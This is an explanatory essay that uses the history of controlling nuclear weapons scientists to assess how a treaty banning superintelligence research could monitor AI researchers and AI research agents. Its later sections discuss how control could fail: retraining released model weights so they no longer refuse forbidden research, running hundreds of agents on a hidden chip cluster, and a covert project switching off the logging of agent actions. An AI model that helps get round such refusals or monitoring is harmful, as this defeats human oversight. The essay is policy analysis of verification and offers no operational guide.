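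Most of these positions qualify because of what the person has access to or handles. A theorist who never works near a weapon might need only the clearance, unless a manager nominates the position for the programme. The programme's designers were mainly concerned with theft, sabotage and accidents.

A wider set of rules covers private life. Since June 2017, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3* has required everyone with access to classified information to report close or continuing ties with foreigners. They must also submit an itinerary and get approval before a private trip abroad, and report any change of route within five working days of returning. People with a Q clearance must report other things too, such as marriages, foreign bank accounts, foreign property, foreign roommates and the adoption of a foreign child.

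Weapons scientists also have to report colleagues who show warning signs, such as unexplained wealth or a refusal to follow security rules. After several espionage cases, co-workers said they had noticed something odd but hadn't known whom to tell.

The rules on reporting foreign travel create a lot of paperwork. When they were extended to contractors in 2021, they covered more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 facilities, according to *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, a notice from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that supervises the contractors. Officials and companies both acknowledged that filing the reports one by one would be difficult.

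Screening many people for a rare offence also produces mostly false alarms. A 2003 National Academies review of lie detectors gave the example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would flag about 1,600 innocent people. An agency that removed everyone the test flagged would lose about a sixth of its staff and still employ two spies.

### Helping another country's programme

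All these checks apply to people who work with government secrets or hold sensitive posts. Part 810 of the federal energy regulations also covers unclassified expertise in private hands. Americans need the Department of Energy's authorisation to help produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad, even indirectly, and the rule applies to knowledge as well as documents and equipment. Civilian reactor work for approved countries has a general authorisation. Work for other countries needs case-by-case approval, as does helping any country with the most sensitive technologies, such as enrichment.

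The best-known prosecution is of Allen Ho, an American nuclear engineer who consulted for China's largest nuclear power company. He recruited American experts to help it design reactor components and check its software, then arranged their contracts, payments and trips to China. A judge sentenced him to two years in prison and fined him $20,000, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*. He admitted conspiring to help the company without authorisation, and the case did not depend on whether he had stolen classified information.

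CNN (2017) called the prosecution rare. The law failed to stop Ho for nineteen years, from 1997 until April 2016, even though he left a long trail of contracts, payments and flights. A lone adviser answering questions by email would have left much less evidence. Since December 2022 the department has also had a procedure for imposing civil fines, which it can use for violations too small for a criminal trial. The maximum fine that year was $112,131.

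### Closed cities

The Soviet Union controlled where its weapons scientists lived. In the 1940s and 1950s it built nuclear cities far from other large towns. Outsiders needed a special pass to visit and residents needed permission to leave, according to Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001). Mapmakers left the cities out. Officials referred to each city by the name of a regional centre and a postal code, such as Krasnoyarsk-26, though the centre might be hundreds of kilometres away.

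In return, residents had higher pay, usually free housing, and a much better choice of food and other goods than the rest of the country. These privileges attracted top graduates from the best universities. They also gave residents something to lose and made foreign jobs less tempting, though few people in the country could travel abroad anyway. The missile cities had fewer restrictions, and most of them appeared on maps.

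The Soviet authorities could go further when someone defied them. Andrei Sakharov, a chief designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, became a human rights campaigner and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. The authorities refused to let him collect it because he knew state secrets. In January 1980 they sent him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, and kept him there for almost seven years. He had lost his security clearance in 1968, but the state still treated his knowledge as a reason to confine him.

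### When the Soviet state stopped paying

The privileges ended when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. State funding for science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, and some nuclear experts went months without pay. Officials later estimated that 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists had worked at several hundred Soviet institutes, along with thousands of junior staff. Western governments feared that some of them would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

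Conditions were still bad at the end of the decade. Tikhonov surveyed staff in five nuclear cities and at three missile enterprises. In the nuclear cities, more than 62 per cent of employees earned under $50 a month, and 58 per cent of experts had taken second jobs. One in seven wanted to work outside Russia. One respondent there said he only wanted to be paid, since "I will be working, not robbing or killing." At the missile enterprises, 21 per cent said they would work in another country's military complex.

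Very few former Soviet weapons specialists are known to have gone to countries such as North Korea or Iran. The only known attempt by a large group came in 1992, when missile specialists from the city of Miass boarded a plane in Moscow for North Korea. Russian authorities removed them before takeoff. The National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) recounts a 1998 press investigation in which two people said about half a dozen of their colleagues from the Soviet biological weapons programme had travelled to Iran.

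Scientists could also pass on their knowledge without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argue that the danger had shifted towards foreign students learning about weapons technology at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 Russia closed a training programme for Iranians at a technical university in St Petersburg. Experts could advise foreigners by telephone, fax or computer, and border guards could not stop them. The short list of known cases may therefore leave out many others.

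### Paying scientists to do something else

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It began work in March 1994 and paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A sister centre opened in Kyiv.

The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes the procedure in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001). A team proposed a project, and its government approved it and certified which members were senior weapons scientists. American officials then checked the project's scientific merit and possible military uses. They rejected a proposal for a rocket to launch several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads. They generally wanted at least half of the team to be senior weapons scientists. Once a project began, the centre paid people directly into their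 bank accounts so that institute directors could not keep the money.

The centre paid senior scientists $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. A hundred days' work brought in at least $2,000. Someone in a nuclear city on less than $50 a month earned under $600 a year, so the centre could more than quadruple their income for a sum that would have been trivial in the West.

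The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow had supported 2,764 projects worth $868 million by the end of 2012, according to its *Annual Report 2012*. About $541 million of that was paid in grants to 75,180 people, an average of roughly $7,200 each over eighteen years. Many of them were junior scientists or technicians.

It is harder to tell whether the money kept people out of weapons work. By the end of 2000, American funds had reached about 9,700 senior scientists. Nobody knew how many there were in total, so this was somewhere between 12 and 32 per cent of them. Three-quarters of the scientists on American-funded projects in 2000 worked on them for 100 days or fewer. Auditors could not ask what they did for the rest of the year, and the agreements let Russians continue nuclear weapons research for their own government. Inspectors had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit.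 Four biological institutes under the Russian defence ministry submitted no proposals, so the programme did not reach their staff.

A parallel programme at the Department of Energy had worse problems. According to Internet Scout's summary of a 1999 audit, the programme spent 63 per cent of its money in the United States, and some of the scientists it supported had continued to assist weapons programmes in Russia and elsewhere. Nine years later, auditors found that many recipients were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons (Digges 2008). Institutes had an obvious reason to hire new people if foreigners would pay for them.

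Russia let the ISTC operate only while the country needed the money. President Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal in 2010, according to the Pentagon agency DTRA (2022), and the centre moved to Kazakhstan in 2015 (ISTC, *Fact Sheets*). Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, told The Moscow Times that the centre had been a lifeline in the 1990s for people who might otherwise have become desperate enough to sell their services.

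### Did the grants change anyone's mind?

The best evidence on whether Western grants made Russian scientists less willing to work for rogue states comes from Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). They surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied without success and 38 per cent had never applied. The State Department's science centre programme paid for the survey to evaluate its own work.

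About a fifth of the scientists said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. In a 2004 lecture, summarised in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, Ball said the share was 12 per cent among scientists with Western grants and 25 per cent among those without. She concluded that the grant programmes worked. Older scientists, women and people living near Moscow were less willing to go, but past weapons work made no difference.

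With about 300 people in each group, the gap is probably not due to chance, since allowing for sampling error puts it between roughly 7 and 19 percentage points. But Western funders chose whom to support, and they may have favoured scientists with Western contacts, who would already have been less interested in Iran. The fairest comparison would be between recipients and failed applicants, but Ball's 25 per cent combines the failed applicants, about 70 people, with those who never applied. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Two equal groups at 12 and 25 per cent would average 18.5 per cent, but Ball's overall figure is 21, possibly because it uses a different weighting.

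The survey also left out the people who mattered most, scientists in the nuclear weapons laboratories, because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused Ball and Gerber access to its institutes.

If 21 per cent of all senior Soviet weapons scientists had felt the same way, 6,000 to 16,000 would have considered leaving. The known cases are a tiny fraction of that. Saying in a survey that you would consider a job in North Korea is much easier than moving your family there. Most respondents also felt a strong duty to Russia and a responsibility for how others used their research, and most approved of controls on weapons researchers working abroad. Grants probably helped by letting scientists act on loyalties they already had.

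### A spy, a salesman and two retired engineers

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist, fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. British security officers had an old report that he was a Communist, but they discounted it because it came from a German consulate under the Nazis. The Americans accepted Britain's assurances and let him into Los Alamos, where he learned how the plutonium bomb worked and gave the Soviets a detailed description. He was caught only after American codebreakers found traces of him in wartime Soviet messages. He confessed in January 1950.

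Historians often estimate that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union out of conviction, had no debts and did excellent work, so most of the warning signs on a modern reporting form would not have applied to him. His political history was a warning sign, but the British employed him anyway because they needed physicists for the war.

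Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm in 1972. The firm worked for Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. Khan's clearance did not cover the most secret designs, but colleagues gave him some to translate. One colleague became suspicious and reported him. Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, later said that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could watch him.

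In Pakistan, A. Q. Khan ran a government laboratory with its own budget and little outside supervision. From the late 1980s, he and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and gave Libya a bomb design. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. How much the army knew is still disputed. Controls on scientists depend on the state that employs them, and Pakistan had made Khan a national hero for breaking another country's rules. Libya received designs and thousands of components but never got an enrichment plant running, because it lacked the engineers and industry to use them.

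The Pakistani engineer Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who had helped build the country's plutonium-producing reactor, left government service in 1999. He and a retired colleague, Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, then founded a charity that worked in Afghanistan. In August 2001 they met Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, and discussed nuclear weapons. By most accounts, Mahmood told him that the hard part was obtaining the nuclear material. Neither Mahmood nor Majeed had designed bombs. Pakistan detained both men that autumn and eventually released them without charge.

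The two engineers had retired, so the state could no longer threaten their salaries or postings. Annual reviews and travel approvals also miss retirees, because they apply to people who still have access. Pakistan later tightened its screening and began monitoring retired staff too. The engineers could advise al-Qaeda but could not supply the reactor or enrichment plant it lacked.

### Sanctions on Iranian specialists

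Governments have fewer options when the scientists work for a hostile state. In December 2006 the UN Security Council froze the foreign assets of named people in Iran's nuclear and missile programmes and told other countries to monitor their travel. By 2010 it required countries to refuse them entry. The Council also told countries to prevent Iranians from receiving specialised training that could help the programmes. These measures lapsed in stages after the 2015 nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered their return in September 2025, though Russia and China reject that step.

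A travel ban is a mild penalty for someone whose work and employer are both at home. The UN Security Council put Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who had led Iran's secret weapons research, on its sanctions list in March 2007, and he went on running a military research organisation for thirteen years. Sanctions may do more to deter people who have not yet chosen a career. When the United States sanctioned 31 people and organisations linked to Fakhrizadeh's group in March 2019, officials warned other scientists of the risk to their careers and finances, but nobody has shown how many heeded the warning.

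### Killings

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four scientists and engineers, mostly with bombs fixed to cars or motorcycles. At least three had links to the nuclear programme. A fifth man, Fereydoon Abbasi, was wounded and later headed Iran's atomic energy organisation. Fakhrizadeh died in November 2020 when a remote-controlled machine gun fired on his car. Iran blamed Israel for all the attacks, and Israel did not officially admit to them at the time.

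In June 2025 Israel openly killed Iranian nuclear scientists as part of a twelve-day war with Iran. It announced that its first strikes, on 13 June, had killed nine, including Abbasi, and its ambassador to France later said at least fourteen had died. Many were killed at home, and some of the strikes also killed relatives and neighbours. The ambassador said losing the whole group had set Iran's programme back by years.

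The earlier killings did not stop Iran from enriching uranium, which was by then an industrial process that thousands of people understood. Iran had about 8,400 centrifuges installed in late 2010 and about 19,000 three years later. After Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 per cent, and in April 2021 Iran began enriching to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of that material. The programme might have grown faster without the killings, and fear may have driven away recruits, but neither effect is visible in these numbers.

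Killing weapon designers could matter more, because fewer people have their skills and much of what they know is tacit. But the 2025 killings coincided with the bombing of Iran's main enrichment sites, after which international inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium. The effects of the killings therefore can't be separated from those of the bombing. Even a large loss of expertise may be temporary, because Iran still has younger physicists and whatever records the dead men left.

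Most lawyers who have written on the subject regard such killings as unlawful, at least outside a war. Human rights law permits a state to kill someone only when that is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat, and a scientist driving to work does not pose one. In wartime, a civilian may not be attacked unless he takes a direct part in the fighting. Under the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, weapons research is generally too remote from the fighting to count, though some of the experts the committee consulted had doubts about exceptional cases such as the atomic scientists of the Second World War. Fakhrizadeh's status was less clear than the others' because he was also an officer in the Revolutionary Guards. Israel argues that it acted in self-defence against a programme meant to destroy it.

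Killing scientists raises moral objections beyond the legal ones. The victims had no trial, and intelligence agencies can misjudge what someone works on. Relatives die too. A government whose scientists are being killed may decide that it needs a bomb after all, and other states may start killing scientists they dislike. The record from 2010 to 2020 does not provide good evidence that the killings prevent the weapon, which a defender would need to argue that a few deaths are better than a nuclear war.

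### Why control was possible at all

A state could control nuclear weapons scientists most easily when it employed nearly all of them. It could refuse a clearance, order a medical examination or move a scientist to a closed city, and scientists complied because their field had no other employer. When the Russian state stopped paying its scientists, foreign governments had to cover part of their salaries. Khan's career shows that control through an employer fails when the employer doesn't want the rules enforced.

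The work also took place at reactors, enrichment plants and test ranges, which are hard to move, so guards could check passes at the gate and auditors knew where to go. The Miass group had to pass through an airport. Controls were much weaker once knowledge could leave by telephone or in a student's notes.

Personnel controls become less reliable as the number of scientists grows, because a single defector can be enough to defeat them. Suppose that one scientist in 10,000 defects in any given year. The chance that nobody defects in a year is then 97 per cent among 300 scientists, but only 5 per cent among 30,000, the lowest estimate for the number of senior Soviet scientists. The Soviet complex was therefore too big for personnel controls alone to have been reliable, even if its scientists were exceptionally loyal.

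Governments could tolerate imperfect control of nuclear scientists for decades because a defector's knowledge, like a bomb design, was useless without fissile material, as Libya and al-Qaeda both found. Once limits on computing power had failed, a defecting AI researcher would face no equivalent barrier.

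## Monitoring AI researchers, and research done by AI systems

Unlike nuclear weapons scientists, most people who can do advanced AI research have never worked for a state, and many learned the subject from public papers. A government would first have to decide how many of them are important enough to monitor.

### How many people would have to be watched

Scher and colleagues estimate the sizes of different groups of AI researchers in the notes to their draft treaty. The smallest group, the people critical to building the most advanced models, probably numbers in the hundreds. David Luan, who ran an AI lab at Amazon, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute".

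Scher and colleagues estimated the number of technical staff at the leading companies by adding up the people credited on six models, including 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. They counted 2,708 and raised the estimate to about 5,000 to cover companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which publish no such lists. Top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people. Millions more have basic technical skills, and 4.8 million have taken one popular online course.

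The table shows what these figures would mean for a monitoring agency. It assumes that each interviewer can see 200 people a year and that, as in the earlier example of the Soviet scientists, one person in 10,000 defects each year.

| Group | Size | Interviewers needed to see everyone once a year | Chance that nobody defects in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical to frontier models | 300 | 2 | 97% |
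| Technical staff at leading companies | 5,000 | 25 | 61% |
| Attendees of top conferences | 70,000 | 350 | 0.1% |
| People with basic skills | 10 million | 50,000 | practically zero |

An intelligence agency could know 300 people personally. It could monitor 5,000 mostly through their employers, since about a dozen companies employ nearly all of them. The 70,000 are spread across universities and firms in many countries, and new students join them every year, so governments would need something like the register of a licensed profession. Nobody could monitor ten million people individually without watching much of the population. Another million or so work for chip-makers and their suppliers, but Scher and colleagues would monitor the companies rather than the individuals, because a few rogue engineers cannot build a chip factory.

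Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure, but the right figure depends on how much computing power a forbidden system needs. Luan was counting people he would trust not to waste a fortune. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes sixteen H100s about a week and costs less than $10,000 at recent rental prices, which a beginner can afford to waste. As the required compute falls, the relevant group grows from hundreds of people towards millions. Discovering a better algorithm will probably still take unusual skill, but using a leaked one may not.

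### Controls that already exist

Governments and companies already restrict some AI researchers, mainly to keep what they know away from rivals.

China has gone furthest. In early 2025 officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang warned leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* describes this as advice, not a ban. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers would reveal China's progress in AI, or that the United States would detain them as bargaining chips.

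China tightened its travel controls on people working in AI in 2026. In March, the authorities summoned two Singapore-based founders of the AI start-up Manus to Beijing, then told them they could not leave China. Officials were examining whether Manus's $2 billion sale to Meta had broken investment rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). By May, restrictions that began at DeepSeek had spread to other private firms, which were asking top researchers to hand in their passports (The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*). heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* adds that founders, researchers and executives whom the state considers strategically important will need official approval to go abroad.

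Both articles rely on one Bloomberg report with unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many people the restrictions cover. Published regulations on foreign investment followed, and since 1 July they have restricted companies from sending technical staff across borders, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* explains.

American law restricts the sharing of knowledge rather than researchers' travel. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company or university needs a licence from the Commerce Department before it shares controlled technology with a foreign national, even one who works in the same building. The rule exempts permanent residents and published information, so it does not cover an open paper on AI training. It also does not limit what American citizens may discover.

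AI companies vet and monitor their staff to protect trade secrets. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of employees and recruits for fear of Chinese espionage. Many employers also run software that records what people do on work devices, and some check badge records and network traffic to catch staff who secretly hold a second job. Scher suggests outside inspectors could oversee similar monitoring under a treaty.

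Monitoring systems can miss a determined insider. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about its AI hardware to a personal account in 2022, and the company took more than a year to notice. Prosecutors said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

None of these measures would stop a researcher from working on superintelligence in their own country for an approved employer. China's travel controls are meant to keep its best researchers productive inside China, but they would still help China enforce a ban, because officials must already have decided which researchers matter most.

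### What the treaty would ask of researchers

Under Article IX of the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials could interview anyone who used to do restricted research or now works close to it. The person's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. The treaty's technical body could keep track of where these people work, and the United States and China could place auditors inside risky organisations, such as companies that once developed advanced models.

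The draft does not explain what happens to someone who refuses an interview. Restricted research could be a crime under the treaty, so an American could decline to answer questions that might incriminate her. Interviews also carry a security risk, because American or Chinese intelligence officers could use them to recruit researchers.

Scher and colleagues also raise the idea of paying researchers to do something else, though no article of the treaty requires it. A ban would put some AI experts out of work, and those with a grievance would be obvious recruits for a covert project. The precedents they cite are the ISTC's grants to former Soviet weapons scientists and Operation Paperclip, in which the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War.

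AI researchers would cost much more than Soviet physicists did. Paying 5,000 people $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year, nearly three times the value of all the projects the ISTC supported in its first eighteen years. Governments that feared extinction could easily afford that. They might not need to pay everyone, because the treaty permits AI research on specific applications such as drug discovery, and many researchers could move into it. But those researchers would be using the same skills on similar hardware, so inspectors would have to keep monitoring them.

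### Objections to monitoring people

AI researchers would be monitored because of what they already know. Resigning would not end the monitoring, since the draft covers people who have *previously* worked on restricted topics and sets no time limit. Nuclear weapons scientists, by contrast, accept intrusive checks in return for access to state secrets, and they can avoid most of those checks by choosing another job.

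The drafters can reply that they ask for fairly little, since the November version tracks only where people work and requires the technical body to keep as much sensitive information confidential as it can. Scher and colleagues also point out that the US government already surveils people extensively, including Americans. That makes the proposal less novel, but it is a weak reason to expand surveillance.

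Monitoring can also fall unfairly on one group. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that came to include many cases against academics, often over undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. Several of these cases failed, and the department ended the programme in 2022 after critics said it treated scientists of Chinese descent as suspects. A treaty that treats the United States and China as equals would give American officials less reason to single out Chinese researchers, though each country would still suspect the other's researchers.

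A government could use a register of experts, including their employers and interview records, to silence its critics. Scher thinks a confidential channel for whistleblowers carries little risk of such abuse because employees choose whether to speak, but that search warrants or monitoring software would need strong safeguards.

Strict controls may also drive researchers away, as heise online warns China's travel restrictions could. The Australian Institute of International Affairs argues that democracies should keep their researchers through better funding and a sense of civic purpose instead of copying China. Both sources are concerned with competition for talent. A state enforcing a ban would welcome researchers leaving the field, but not moving to a country outside the treaty. To prevent such moves, it would need nearly every other country to join the treaty, or it would have to stop some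 researchers from emigrating.

The best defence of monitoring researchers is the drafters' argument that the alternative, inspecting ordinary people's computers, would be worse. This argument is strong for the 5,000 and weaker for the 70,000. It fails if millions of people need watching, because monitoring them would be nearly as intrusive as inspecting everyone's computer.

### How much research AI systems already do

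All these controls assume that people do the research. At the leading companies, AI systems now do a growing share of it.

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 per cent in March. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story on KSL, adds that people and AI worked together on more than 90 per cent of the research, and that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents (running copies of a model that carry out tasks) were active on the company's main internal platform at any time.

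The estimate uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, but Anthropic used its own models to rate its own models' work. The estimate also measures the share of work rather than the share of progress, so a model could lead many routine tasks while people made the few decisions that mattered. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let independent evaluators monitor such figures.

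Other evidence from the company supports this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering, such as writing code and supervising training, and research, which includes deciding what to try next. Models were already strong at engineering, so the company tested their judgement. At difficult moments in real research sessions, it compared the next step Claude proposed with the one the human researcher chose. Claude's choice was at least as good 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People may choose worse than usual at difficult moments, which would make Claude look better by comparison, but that would not explain the improvement.

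METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it about 1.8-fold.

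Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, the evaluators had not expected such a result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold for the year. In a separate METR review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026), the evaluators agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

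Models still fall short of a good employee in some jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six leading models on the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of staff. But a covert project needs only some of an employee's abilities. Its agents don't have to write good reports if they can propose changes to a training program, run them and keep whatever works.

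This undermines an assumption in the draft treaty. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for their use alone to bring superintelligence much closer. Inspectors could therefore focus on detecting new training runs, which are easier to recognise. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could do much of the research, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well.

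### Why models are harder to control than people

A security clearance depends on a person having a past to investigate, such as through interviews with relatives, and something to lose, such as a career. A copy of an AI model has neither. Its developer may have trained it to refuse forbidden research, but someone who has its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, can often retrain it to comply.

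Copies of an AI system are also far easier to produce and move than human researchers, who take many years to educate. A model with 670 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a fast home internet connection can send it abroad in about an hour and a half without anyone having to travel.

By a rough calculation, a small hidden cluster of 16 H100s could run about 400 AI agents at once. Running a model takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token it produces, and many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the 670-billion-parameter model uses 40 billion, each token takes 80 billion FLOP. The 16 H100s, working at a tenth of their full speed, could then produce 20,000 tokens a second, or 50 for each agent. The 400 agents would nearly match the number of people credited on GPT-5, and they could work day and night. Memory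 limits might reduce the number, and agents running on a model of that size may be much less capable than OpenAI's staff.

They would also have no chips left for experiments, and that could be the bigger constraint. If researchers can judge the most important ideas only in large training runs, as the work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests, hundreds of extra agents would mostly wait for the same sixteen chips. METR found its speed-up at a company with enormous data centres, so its result is weak evidence about a project run from a garage. Scher notes that nobody outside the companies knows how much a shortage of compute slows AI research.

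If AI labour does help a small project, a research ban delays superintelligence by much less. In the most favourable case of the simple model given earlier, a ban that cut research effort to a tenth made the compute margin last 42 years. If a few researchers ran AI agents that brought total effort back up to half its old level, the margin would last a little over eight years, even if every other researcher obeyed the law.

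Scher argues that until AI can do the research, a covert project needs both human experts and computing power, so a government can stop it by controlling either. Once AI can do the research, the project needs only computing power. Governments would turn to monitoring researchers because limits on chips were failing, but automated research would leave them dependent on those limits again.

Automation makes enforcement easier in one respect, because few people object when a company records everything its AI agents do, whereas monitoring a person's every action at work is oppressive. Scher, citing his earlier work with Mark, expects fewer legal and moral objections to watching AI systems closely. Anthropic already screens each action its agents take on its main platform before they carry it out. In August 2026, it blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000.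 A treaty inspector could learn more from such records than from an annual interview with a researcher.

Monitoring research done by AI agents still raises privacy problems, because the agents' instructions come from people. Checking public use of AI models for signs of forbidden research would require software to read customers' requests. A British bill would forbid automated AI research outright, but records of such research exist only if the operator keeps them. A legal company can log every step, but a covert project would switch the logging off.

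### The stock of released weights

To automate its research, a covert project would need unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough model. It could steal the weights, and Scher doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state. But many developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes theft unnecessary. Governments can forbid further releases, much as 41 countries agreed in 2013 to restrict exports of certain hacking software, but they cannot recall copies that people already have.

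Anyone who breaks a ban could get at least as much research help as the models downloaded before it started can provide. If those models can do little research unaided, a violator still needs skilled people, who can be interviewed, tracked through employment records or offered paid alternatives. These measures would miss a violator who needs only the weights and some chips because the models can do most of the research.

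Models with publicly available weights have recently lagged the best private models by months. Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months. Even if that estimate is far too high, capable research models may already be on thousands of private hard drives if a government waits a few years to impose a ban. Someone would still have to decide to break the law, obtain the chips and start the agents, but that person might never have attended an AI conference or appeared on any register of researchers.

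## Checking compliance with a research ban

Governments that agreed to ban AI research would want evidence that the others were complying. Scher's June 2026 paper on verification lists 28 measures that might help, using the MIRI draft as its model treaty. Scher uses "restricted research" to mean only the research that the draft bans, not the controlled research that it allows to continue under supervision.

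He does not specify which research to ban, although that choice largely determines how hard compliance is to check. If a treaty banned all new training, inspectors would only have to tell whether a chip was training a model or running a finished one. He expects most realistic definitions of banned research to be harder to enforce by monitoring chips.

### Three kinds of violator

The most dangerous violator would be a state running a secret project like the wartime Manhattan Project, with excellent security and perhaps hidden data centres. Other governments might not know the project existed. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek is very good at building AI, but it generally obeys the law and inspectors know where to find it. A rogue academic has few resources, may act out of conviction, and would probably advance slowly unless a new paradigm emerged.

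Inspectors checking a company have to find out what a known group of people is doing, but they must discover that a covert project exists before they can stop it. If a state runs the project, the national agency that should be looking for it may be helping to hide it.

Scher sorts his measures by what they target:

| Target | Measures, in Scher's order of priority |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; spying on known suspects; searching for unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detectors; sting operations |
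| Declared organisations (12) | Automated code review; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; statements signed by several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; teaching researchers the rules; record-keeping; testing AI models for unexplained gains; secured workplaces |
| Declared chips (5) | Inspecting training runs for new methods; screening what people ask AI models to do; checking training data; classifying what chips are doing; letting chips run only approved models |
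| Spread of tools and knowledge (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; securing existing algorithms and data |

The ranking is an informal judgement of benefits and drawbacks. Five of the 28 measures make violations less likely rather than checking for them. For example, leaders could declare that banned research is a serious offence even when a superior orders it. The precedent is a 1973 directive in which the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

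### Paying people to report violations

A secret project needs staff, and any of them could report it. Scher proposes secure, anonymous channels with large rewards, modelled on the programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), if someone volunteers original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the agency must pay out 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects. By the end of fiscal 2024, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each.

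The SEC's payments have since shrunk. WNN's *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* puts them at $600 million in fiscal 2023, $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025. The agency also had to sort through about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. It rewarded 48 people that year.

Paying whistleblowers out of the violator's fines doesn't fit a covert state project very well. One whistleblower in the SEC's report substantially advanced an investigation but received nothing because the agency had not yet collected any money. A state hiding a superintelligence project would presumably pay no fine, so the treaty's members would have to fund fixed rewards themselves. Scher adds that they could offer asylum to the whistleblower's family.

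Rewards for reporting violations work best against large projects. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in any year. If 300 people know, there is a 95 per cent chance that somebody reports it that year, but if only five know, the chance is 5 per cent. A project that uses AI agents instead of staff has fewer people who could report it, however much research it does.

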